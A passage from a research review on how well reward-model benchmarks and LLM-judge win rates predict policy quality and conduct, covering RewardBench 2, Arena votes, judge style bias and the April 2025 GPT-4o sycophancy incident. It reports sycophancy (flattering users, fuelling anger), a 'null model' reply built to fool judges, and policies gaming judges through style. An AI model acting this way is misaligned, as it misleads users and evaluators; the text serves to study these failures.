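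The choice of model used to generate the answers also mattered. Malik and colleagues tried stronger ones, including the finished Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but too many of each model's 16 answers were right for the reward model's selection to make much difference. A repeat of the study with a test of honesty would have the same problem whenever a model's 16 answers were all honest or all contained the same lie, because even a perfect reward model could not select a more honest one.

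### Seventeen training runs

For the second check, Malik and colleagues trained policies from Tülu 3 8B SFT with 17 different reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. They measured performance as the average score over nine tests. The starting model scored 54.1, and a version of Tülu trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, scored 60.3.

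The table shows six of the 17 runs. Tülu and Skywork, in the second column, are two public collections of preference data.

| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
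| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

A very bad reward model produced a very bad policy, but above that level the benchmark score did not predict how good the policy would be. Nine reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7, about as good as the DPO version. The correlation between benchmark score and policy score among these nine was about −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few runs.

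The reward model in the last row had the highest benchmark score of the 17 and was the best at choosing among 16 answers, yet the policy it trained barely improved on its starting point. The problem seems to be a mismatch between reward model and policy. Malik and colleagues built this reward model from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat model, while the policy was a Tülu model. Both descend from the same base model, so the mismatch comes from their later training. The other two reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also did poorly, and a weaker drift penalty didn't help. Reward models trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO, did somewhat better but still fell short of the plateau. Without the three reward models trained on flipped labels, the correlation across the remaining 14 runs is about −0.7.

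Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of a top reward model and rebuilding it on one's own policy instead of downloading the model. Their figures probably understate the differences between reward models. They report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so a reward model that briefly improves a policy and then ruins it would still look good.

The nine tests come from a suite that Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) assembled to guide the training of the models in *Tülu 3*. Only two of the suite's twelve entries, TruthfulQA and an average over six safety tests, measure much about conduct, so at most two of the nine tests do. An average like this can rise while safety gets worse. When Lambert and colleagues applied DPO to their largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, its average on everything except safety rose from 76.3 to 79.0, while its safety score fell from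 87.7 to 85.5. The average including safety still rose, from 77.5 to 79.6.

Two of the 17 runs come close to a controlled comparison of reward models that differ in safety. Both reward models started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, with the same learning rate and one pass through the data, but one was trained on the Tülu preferences and the other on Skywork's. The first scored 78.7 in the Safety domain and the second 91.1. The policies trained with them averaged 59.5 and 58.5 over nine tests, but these averages don't show whether the second policy was safer.

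### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the difference. The algorithm makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average for that prompt, so if all the answers a policy generates get nearly the same score, the policy learns almost nothing.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a theorem. The relevant quantity is the variance of the scores across the policy's own answers to a prompt, which is the same as half the average squared gap between two of them:

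$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi_\theta}\left[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\right].$$

They proved a lower bound on the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to the average of this variance over the training prompts, raised to the power −1/3, so if the average is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's reward, however accurate the reward model is.

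Multiplying all the scores by ten wouldn't necessarily fix the problem. A reward model may clearly separate good answers from terrible ones but give almost equal scores to the answers this policy writes. A policy that writes both good and terrible answers could learn quickly from the same reward model. The best reward model therefore depends on the policy, and a single ranking can't be right for every policy. This may be part of what went wrong with the Llama-based reward models, although Malik and colleagues didn't test it.

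Razin and colleagues demonstrated the effect by treating an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. They made a copy that ranked every pair of answers exactly as ArmoRM did but gave scores that were closer together. They used this copy to train a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, then trained the same policy with each of five ordinary reward models, whose accuracy on the policy's own answers was only 59% to 66%. The perfectly accurate copy raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. After one pass through the data, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

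These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, so they show what can happen, not what usually happens. Razin and colleagues also give reasons to value accuracy. Less accurate reward models tend to be easier to exploit, and in longer runs the true reward levelled off sooner under them and sometimes fell. For best-of-N sampling, where the size of the gaps between rewards doesn't matter, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that accuracy correlated strongly with performance for best-of-16 but weakly for PPO. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had already reported the same difference, and also found that reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

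In a larger follow-up, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four policies with each of 13 reward models and also found that benchmark accuracy predicted the outcome poorly. They then stopped counting mistakes that were unlikely to matter, such as ranking a bad answer above a better one when both scored below the policy's average. This usually improved the predictions, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

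Some reward-model errors even speed up training. In one of Shang and colleagues' examples, the best answer is worth 1 but the policy rarely writes it, a mediocre answer worth 0.8 is much more common, and everything else is worth −1. A policy trained on these true values gets stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy goes straight to the best one. A brief refusal of a harmful request might be this kind of mediocre answer. It is acceptable and easy to produce, so a policy might settle on it before learning to explain the danger or offer something better.

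The same theory suggests a problem for safety benchmarks. Shang and colleagues proved, for a simplified policy, that if two rewards differ only on answers the starting policy is very unlikely to write, the policies trained on them stay close together for a long time. Malik and colleagues had trouble finding unsafe answers for their Safety domain because most recent models refuse when they should, so they had to use deliberately unsafe models and tell others to misbehave. How a reward model scores such answers may have almost no effect on a policy that is very unlikely to write them.

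Both studies used a reward model as the true reward, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model, so "better" again means some mix of skill and conduct. Shang and colleagues also measured win rates with a GPT judge and saw similar trends.

### Letting the public vote

Frick and colleagues wanted a benchmark tied to what users prefer after training, so they trained policies with nine reward models and put those policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for one.

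The experiment was well controlled. Every policy started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each of the nine reward models ranked these same answers. The top-ranked answer became the chosen one, and the rejected answer was taken from a randomly drawn rank, with the same draw used for all nine models. DPO on these pairs then produced one policy per reward model. Over six days in September 2024, visitors cast 12,190 votes on these policies and a few comparison models that had not had this training.

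The best policy earned an Arena score of 1216, against 1178 for the model it started from. On the usual scale for these scores, a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored between 1172 and 1176, no better than the starting model, although their reward models were popular and had high RewardBench scores. Across the nine policies, the original RewardBench score was negatively correlated with the Arena votes.

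Frick and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would have predicted the result. They had 16,038 older votes from Chatbot Arena and 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Simple accuracy on the older votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77 with the new votes. Using each reward model's weaker categories instead of its average raised this to 0.80, perhaps because a policy in training can exploit any weakness. Accuracy at picking correct answers also predicted the votes, but less well.

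How well a reward model ranked whole chatbots was nearly useless for predicting the results of training with it. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, the group's shorter account, gives an example in a table. On hard prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B put 20 chatbots in almost the same order as the voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but it agreed with individual votes only 57% of the time. The policy it trained was one of the four that showed no improvement. This makes sense because training uses comparisons between single answers.

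With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics before choosing accuracy, so 0.77 is probably somewhat too high. They caution that PPO might give different results.

A bigger problem for our purposes is that voters seem to favor length and style as well as correctness. The same table includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, going by its name, prefers the longer answer. It agreed with 59.8% of votes on hard prompts, a higher rate than three of the nine reward models in the experiment, but did worse than chance at identifying correct answers. When Frick and colleagues corrected the Arena scores for style, accuracy on the older votes predicted the scores slightly less well, while the measures based on correct answers predicted them about as well as before.

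They also removed potentially harmful conversations from the older votes and unsafe prompts from the training set. This is a sensible precaution when publishing data, but it removes many cases where a helpful answer differs from a responsible one. Voters who ask ordinary questions can't easily tell whether a model would lie or help with a crime.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models are language models that write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these judges. RRM-32B scored 88.5 on RewardBench 2 and Qwen3-14B scored 87.9. These scores are for pairs of answers, so guessing would earn 50%. The judges also scored within a point of each other on two other benchmarks.

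Lai and colleagues used two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train the same starting policy, Qwen3-8B, with the same set-up. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's test scores improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

Lai and colleagues looked for an explanation in the judges' written reasons. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. One reply sympathises and suggests ways to recover. The other discusses the amygdala and recommends more practice. The judge correctly prefers the first reply, but gives its bullet points as the reason. The researchers call this spurious correctness, and measure it as the share of correct verdicts whose reasons don't match a reference explanation. On RewardBench 2, that share was 36.7% for RRM-32B and 20.1% for Qwen3-14B.

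This is a plausible account of the collapse. A policy trained with a judge that scores bullet points highly can earn more reward by adding them, and the judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers won't reveal this if the better answers also happen to use them. This account is also the closest any of these studies comes to examining what a reward model favours, which can differ between two judges that agree on nearly every label.

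The evidence for this idea is limited. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations for RewardBench 2 and also decided whether a judge's reasons matched them, although Lai and colleagues checked its decisions against human annotators. There may be several good reasons to prefer an answer, so a judge's reason could be good without matching the reference. A language model's stated reason also isn't necessarily what produced its verdict, so a judge could learn to mention empathy while still preferring answers because they have bullet points.

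Lai and colleagues next trained their own judges, rewarding some for every correct verdict and others only when their reasons matched too. The second kind produced better policies, averaging 61.7 against 59.4 for the larger judges. They report that accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at only 0.38 with policy performance, compared with 0.92 for a score that also required matching reasons. Much of that contrast comes from the one collapse, with RRM-32B. Their published figures for the other six judges give correlations of about 0.66 and 0.81.

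The policy that averaged 61.7 had started at 53.9. Its scores rose by 13 to 34 points on three chat tests but fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points on all five tests of mathematics, science, programming and precise instruction following. So the better reward did not make the policy more capable in the usual sense. The chat gains do not establish that its conduct improved either, because language models grade chat tests of this kind and have biases of their own. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a small reward model raised scores on an earlier version of one of these tests, Arena-Hard, mainly by making answers longer. Lai and colleagues did control for length in training. Their policy may have become more considerate, better organised, or just better at producing answers that sound good, and none of the eight tests was designed to distinguish these.

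### The case for accuracy tests

Despite these results, the designers of accuracy benchmarks have good arguments for them. Malik and colleagues can test a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters in about eight minutes, whereas a training run followed by human evaluation takes days and costs far more. They chose questions with definite right answers partly to avoid imposing one group's tastes on everyone. They consider a good score necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF, which is a weaker claim than critics sometimes attribute to them, and the runs with flipped labels support it.

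Another advantage of accuracy over tests of the finished policy is that it measures the reward directly. Bai and colleagues' helpfulness-only reward model had below-chance accuracy, which was informative because the labels were about harm. RewardBench 2 is therefore weak for judging alignment mostly because of what it averages and what its designers checked it against. A reward model's Safety score on its own gives some evidence of which answers the model favours. Other benchmarks use labels about cultural or personal values. One of them, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), criticises earlier work for checking accuracy against indirect measures such as question-answering tests and generic LLM judges.

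### From capability to conduct

One might hope that a benchmark which predicts capability well also predicts good conduct, since more capable models often score better on everything. How far this works depends on how closely the two are related. If a benchmark has a correlation of $r$ with the capability of policies, and capability has a correlation of $s$ with their honesty, then the benchmark's correlation with honesty must lie in the range

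$$rs \pm \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)}.$$

In the best-of-16 study, $r$ was 0.87. If $s$ were 0.3, the benchmark's correlation with honesty could be anywhere from −0.21 to 0.73. That correlation is certain to be positive only if $s$ is above 0.49. For the policies trained with PPO, $r$ was weaker, so the range is wider.

Votes have the same limitation, since voters may like flattery or confident guesses.

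Researchers could measure the missing correlation with existing methods. Malik and colleagues had 17 trained policies, and Frick and colleagues had nine. Running propensity tests on each policy would take little compute compared with training it, and researchers could then compare the results with each reward model's Safety score. For the two Tülu-based reward models that scored 78.7 and 91.1 on safety, this would show whether the 12-point gap made any difference to the policy.

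## Win rates scored by language models

Frick and colleagues compared their policies by public vote, but papers on preference training usually use a language model as the judge. This LLM judge compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A policy's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. A higher win rate can reflect better skill or conduct, or only a style that the judge tends to pick.

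### From verdicts to a win rate

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into an early chatbot demo. In the procedure described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, receives the two answers in random order and estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline would score 50% against itself.

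Arena-Hard-Auto uses more difficult prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), Li, Chiang and colleagues started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo checked each one for seven qualities, such as complexity, domain knowledge and the need for problem-solving, and the researchers picked 500 that scored highly. The judge writes its own answer to each prompt, then compares the tested model's answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It does this twice, swapping the order of the answers, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. A Bradley–Terry fit turns these into a win rate against the older GPT-4, and resampling the verdicts gives a margin of error. MT-Bench, an older test with 160 prompts, usually has the judge score each answer out of ten.

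These win rates weren't designed to measure values. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which announced Arena-Hard, lists the ability to "robustly separate model capability" first among its requirements. Under Arena-Hard's standard instructions, the judge looks for mistakes and considers whether the answers are helpful, relevant, concise and, where needed, creative. The instructions don't mention harm, or honesty as distinct from accuracy.

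The tests are popular because they are cheap and predict public votes well. Li and colleagues put the cost of testing a model at $20 for Arena-Hard and $10 for AlpacaEval. *RainbowPO* (2024), a preference-training paper, describes AlpacaEval as "fast, cheap, replicable, and validated against 20K human annotations". These are good reasons to use AlpacaEval to predict what people will prefer.

Researchers often claim to have reduced harm or improved reasoning with little evidence beyond win rates scored by language models, as Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) note in *Style Outweighs Substance*. They list 19 papers on training methods. One of the nine from 2022 and 2023 relied entirely on LLM judges in its main text, compared with seven of the ten from 2024.

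### Does the judge reward style?

Feuer and colleagues compared how several benchmarks ranked eight leading models. Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of questions with known answers. HELM and LiveBench had a correlation of 0.94 with each other.

With only eight models, these correlations are very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from about −0.42 to 0.86 for the correlation of 0.40, and from 0.25 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.81. LiveBench consists mostly of coding, mathematics, reasoning and similar tasks, so a weak correlation with it would mean that Arena-Hard measures something besides those skills, but that could be good conduct, style or something else.

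They then rewrote the judge's instructions to name five criteria, and asked for a verdict on each before the overall verdict. The judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows how closely the models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores, averaged over the judges.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
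| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The judges' verdicts on style may partly reflect overall approval of an answer, so they don't establish that the judges decide on style and ignore the rest. Each judge gave all its verdicts in a single reply, and its overall preference for an answer may have influenced its verdict on style. When Feuer and colleagues analysed 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgements, those on style, completeness and correctness mostly rose and fell together.

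The safety scores are more relevant here. They were nearly identical for most models, as one would expect on technical prompts, and in the analysis of GPT-4o's judgements they were almost unrelated to the other criteria. Safety could therefore hardly have changed the ranking, even if the judges had given it a lot of weight.

### One wrong fact against a page of sarcasm

Correlations can't show what causes a judge's verdict, so Feuer and colleagues also altered the replies of their top-scoring model, a small Llama 3 model that had ranked above GPT-4. They made one kind of change at a time to all the replies, and used GPT-4o mini, a small, inexpensive model, as the judge.

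| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The paper's most striking result, the contrast between 13% and 96%, compares two changes of very different sizes. In the published example, a user wants to build a chatbot that answers questions from spreadsheets and PDFs. The researchers made the answer wrong by changing one line of a long reply, so that it recommends formatting the data inconsistently. GPT-4o mini made it sarcastic by rewriting nearly every line, under instructions to be as "cynical, sarcastic, rude and jeering as possible". Many people would probably also prefer a polite answer with one bad line to a page of jeering. A fairer test would have put errors in as many lines as the sarcasm changed.

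The 13% loss matters even without the comparison, because a policy that pleasantly stated one important falsehood in every answer would keep 87% of its score. The loss from brevity is also hard to defend, because the judge was instructed not to favour longer answers, although the shortened versions did drop some useful detail. The judges did penalise answers stuffed with references to look authoritative, cutting the score by about half.

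### Higher win rates after preference training

Feuer and colleagues also tested models before and after DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs. The rows show three starting models, named after the data used for their earlier training.

| Starting model | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
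| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

Arena-Hard scores rose every time while world knowledge fell, so greater knowledge can't explain the higher win rates. Better conduct doesn't explain much either, because safety clearly improved only for Magpie. Another table in the paper lists UltraChat's safety score after DPO as 46.8, which would be a decline. Style is therefore the most likely source of most of the gain, though these tests don't measure style directly.

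### SOS-Bench and the meaning of honesty

As a remedy, Feuer and colleagues propose SOS-Bench, which combines existing tests into a set of more than 150,000 questions with known answers. It gives the three separate scores in the table above. They use these scores to represent the three aims of Askell and colleagues, with instruction following for helpfulness, safety for harmlessness, and world knowledge for honesty. They argue that world knowledge fits honesty because a model can't tell the truth if it doesn't know what the truth is.

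This is true, but a model that knows the truth can still lie. The world-knowledge score also includes competition mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, so a model that gets better at algebra counts as more honest. In the invented example from the start of the report, the model trained with reward A only gained knowledge, while the one trained with reward B stopped misstating what it knew. Under SOS-Bench's definition, the first would count as more honest than the second. By the same definition, DPO made all three models in the table less honest, though the scores show only that they answered fewer questions correctly.

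Part of the safety score has the reverse problem. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and the score awards points for wrong answers, so a model can raise its safety score by losing knowledge of biology. Better parts of the score include StrongREJECT, which checks how models respond to harmful requests, and XSTest, which checks whether they also refuse harmless requests that look dangerous.

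SOS-Bench removes the effect of the judge's style preferences, but its honesty score relies on knowledge questions, so it also measures capability. Replacing those questions with a test like MASK, which first establishes what a model believes, would fix the most serious part of this problem. Even with this flaw, reporting the three scores separately is better than reporting one win rate.

### Correcting for length

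Length is the best-known style bias. AlpacaEval's designers did not correct for it at first because people showed a similar preference for longer answers. Once developers began competing on the leaderboard, it became clear that the bias was easy to exploit. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3% when the model was told to give as much detail as possible and 22.9% when it was told to be concise.

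Their correction estimates how much length affects the judge and then removes that part. For each instruction $x$, it models the chance of a win as

$$P(\text{win}) = \mathrm{logistic}\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right) + \psi\gamma_x\right), \qquad \mathrm{logistic}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the tested model's advantage over the baseline apart from length, $\Delta$ is how much longer its answer is, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $\Delta$, and $\phi$ is the judge's sensitivity to the length difference. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The corrected win rate sets $\Delta$ to zero and averages over all instructions.

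Suppose $\theta = -0.4$, $\phi = 1$, and the last term is zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$, and the model wins with probability $\mathrm{logistic}(0.36)$, or 59%. At equal length the probability is $\mathrm{logistic}(-0.4)$, or 40%, so the model appeared to beat the baseline only because its answer was longer.

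On the real leaderboard, the length correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The win rate of one open model, trained and filtered with a reward model called PairRM, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Its answers were 28% longer than the baseline's on average, so length accounted for some of the gain that seemed to come from the reward model.

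The length correction is incomplete. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a single model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed. The correction also doesn't separate padding from useful detail, or adjust for headings, lists and tone.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gives the same reply to every prompt. It earned a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval and a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard. The researchers designed the reply to fool the judge, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary models. But training a policy to score well with a judge is also a search for high-scoring replies, and the null model shows that a reply can score well without reflecting any ability or values.

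### Are newer judges better?

The evidence on length bias is mixed. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026, on answer pairs from MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They conclude that length bias has shrunk a lot, but caution that they used only one set of instructions.

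These correlations look too small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, but all 21 judges had correlations about half that size or smaller. The judges also agreed with 79% to 85% of the human votes on these pairs, excluding ties. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes from the surface form of the answers alone, so one would expect surface form to have some visible effect on the judges' verdicts. Perhaps combining the two orders of each pair cancelled out that effect.

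A more controlled test found that length bias depends on the judge. For *Judging the Judges* (2026), Soumik padded answers without adding facts and had five judge models, released in 2024 and 2025, compare them with the originals. Llama 3.3 70B chose the padded answer 44 percentage points more often than the original, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 40 points more often. GPT-4o showed almost no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter original slightly more often.

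Formatting had a larger effect. Soumik paired answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bold text and bullet points. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured markdown by 76 points, Claude Sonnet 4 by 68, Llama by 40 and GPT-4o by 10. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. If training with a reward model only made a policy add headings and bullet points, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the policy a win rate of about 88%, counting ties as half a win. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) examined 12 types of bias and likewise found that irrelevant features still sway strong judges.

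A judge that ignored style could still be a poor judge of honesty. Chen and colleagues made small edits to scientific claims so that they went further than the evidence allowed, for instance by changing "may improve" to "improves". Human annotators confirmed which edits did this. The researchers set seven judges to be about equally steady, keeping their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits, such as reordering clauses. The same judges changed their verdict after only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim overreach and 21.0% of those that deleted a hedge. Such judges would usually fail to penalize a policy that had learned to sound more certain than it should.

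### Giving the judge a rubric

Telling judges what to look for has helped less than one might hope in correcting any hidden priorities. When Soumik gave judges a rubric with five criteria, their agreement with human votes on MT-Bench changed by between −1.0 and +2.2 points. Asking them to reason step by step did more to reduce their preference for markdown, which fell from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

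*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) reviews evidence that judges often substitute their own reading of a criterion for the one in the prompt, and blur criteria that should be separate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten models judged whether answers were accurate. Detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1, although the judges' accuracy rarely changed much. Scores from two studies with different judges or prompts are therefore not comparable.

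Soumik's rubric covers accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, so it measures quality rather than values. Feuer and colleagues included safety, but on prompts where it rarely came up. These experiments don't show how well a judge would apply a rubric about honesty or flattery to answers that differ in those respects.

### When a win rate can support an alignment claim

A win rate is useful evidence about alignment if the judge answers a specific question about conduct, the comparison controls for style, and the judge is independent of the reward model. The policies also have to be trained the same way except for the reward model, and the prompts have to create some incentive to misbehave.

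A judge model can be asked "Which answer claims more than the evidence supports?" This names a specific tendency, unlike "Which answer is better?", which is too broad, and researchers can check whether the judge can detect it. Following Chen and colleagues, they could delete the hedges from some answers and only reformat others. A suitable judge's verdicts would change with the deletions but not with the formatting. Repeating the test also matters because *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that 13.6% of single verdicts flipped on a second run at a high randomness setting, enough to reverse a close result.

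Researchers can control for style by converting both answers to plain text before the judge sees them, and by adjusting statistically for length and other features. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* makes this adjustment by adding such features to the Bradley–Terry model. Adjustment can also hide some of a real improvement, for example when a more honest policy writes longer answers because it explains its doubts. The win rate is therefore worth reporting both with and without the adjustment.

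The judge's independence matters because using a judge that shares the reward model's preferences is close to rerunning the reward model. In the DPO experiments by Feuer and colleagues, GPT-4 labeled the preference data, UltraFeedback, and a later version of GPT-4 judged the results. Some of the increase in Arena-Hard scores may therefore show only that the policies learned to match GPT-4's preferences.

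Judges may also favour their own writing, though this is hard to establish. When Dubois and colleagues used Mistral Large as the judge, its own win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 45.5%, compared with 32.7% under a GPT-4 judge. But Mistral Large also gave the other models higher win rates, and the ranking stayed the same. Using a judge from another company helps with both problems but isn't enough, since Soumik's judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta all favoured markdown. People should also check a sample of the verdicts without knowing which policy wrote which answer.

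Suppose that two policies differ only in the reward used to train them, and an independent judge that passes the hedge test finds the one trained with the new reward more candid about uncertainty in 60% of plain-text comparisons. If the two also do equally well on questions with known answers, the new reward has probably changed how the policy behaves. A 60% win rate on "which answer is better" could reflect the same change, but it could also result from greater use of bullet points.

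## GPT-4o's sycophantic update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, and the users who tried it before release seemed to like it.

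### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gives more detail about the training.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several rewards, for things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how ChatGPT uses memory (what it retains about a user), and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

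A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores a frank reply two points above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply three points above the frank one. The frank reply leads by half a point if the thumbs reward makes up 30% of the total, but trails by half a point if it makes up 50%. Several small changes could each leave the frank reply ahead when tested alone but put it behind when combined.

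### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness produced generally good results. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. The signs were also positive in an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users.

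Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which they weren't explicitly checking for. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The company therefore had to weigh a few testers' unease against good quantitative results, and it released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

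The A/B test was a particularly weak check on this update. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model to get better ratings, so an improvement in them is little evidence of anything else.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

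So the usual evidence for a new reward model, capability benchmarks and approval, looked fine while the model's conduct got worse.

The case is much weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI changed several things together, and it has published neither sycophancy scores from before and after the update nor results from a training run without the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have played a part. We have to look at experiments to find out whether rewarding approval makes models sycophantic.

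### Agreement in preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already explored this idea in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data that Anthropic had collected for its first assistant. GPT-4 labelled each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model used these labels to predict which reply people chose. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, but the effect was modest. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and being more truthful also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

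Users are often right, so a preference for agreement isn't necessarily a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore sorted users' claims by whether they were valid. The table shows how much more often the more agreeable reply was preferred than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
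|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

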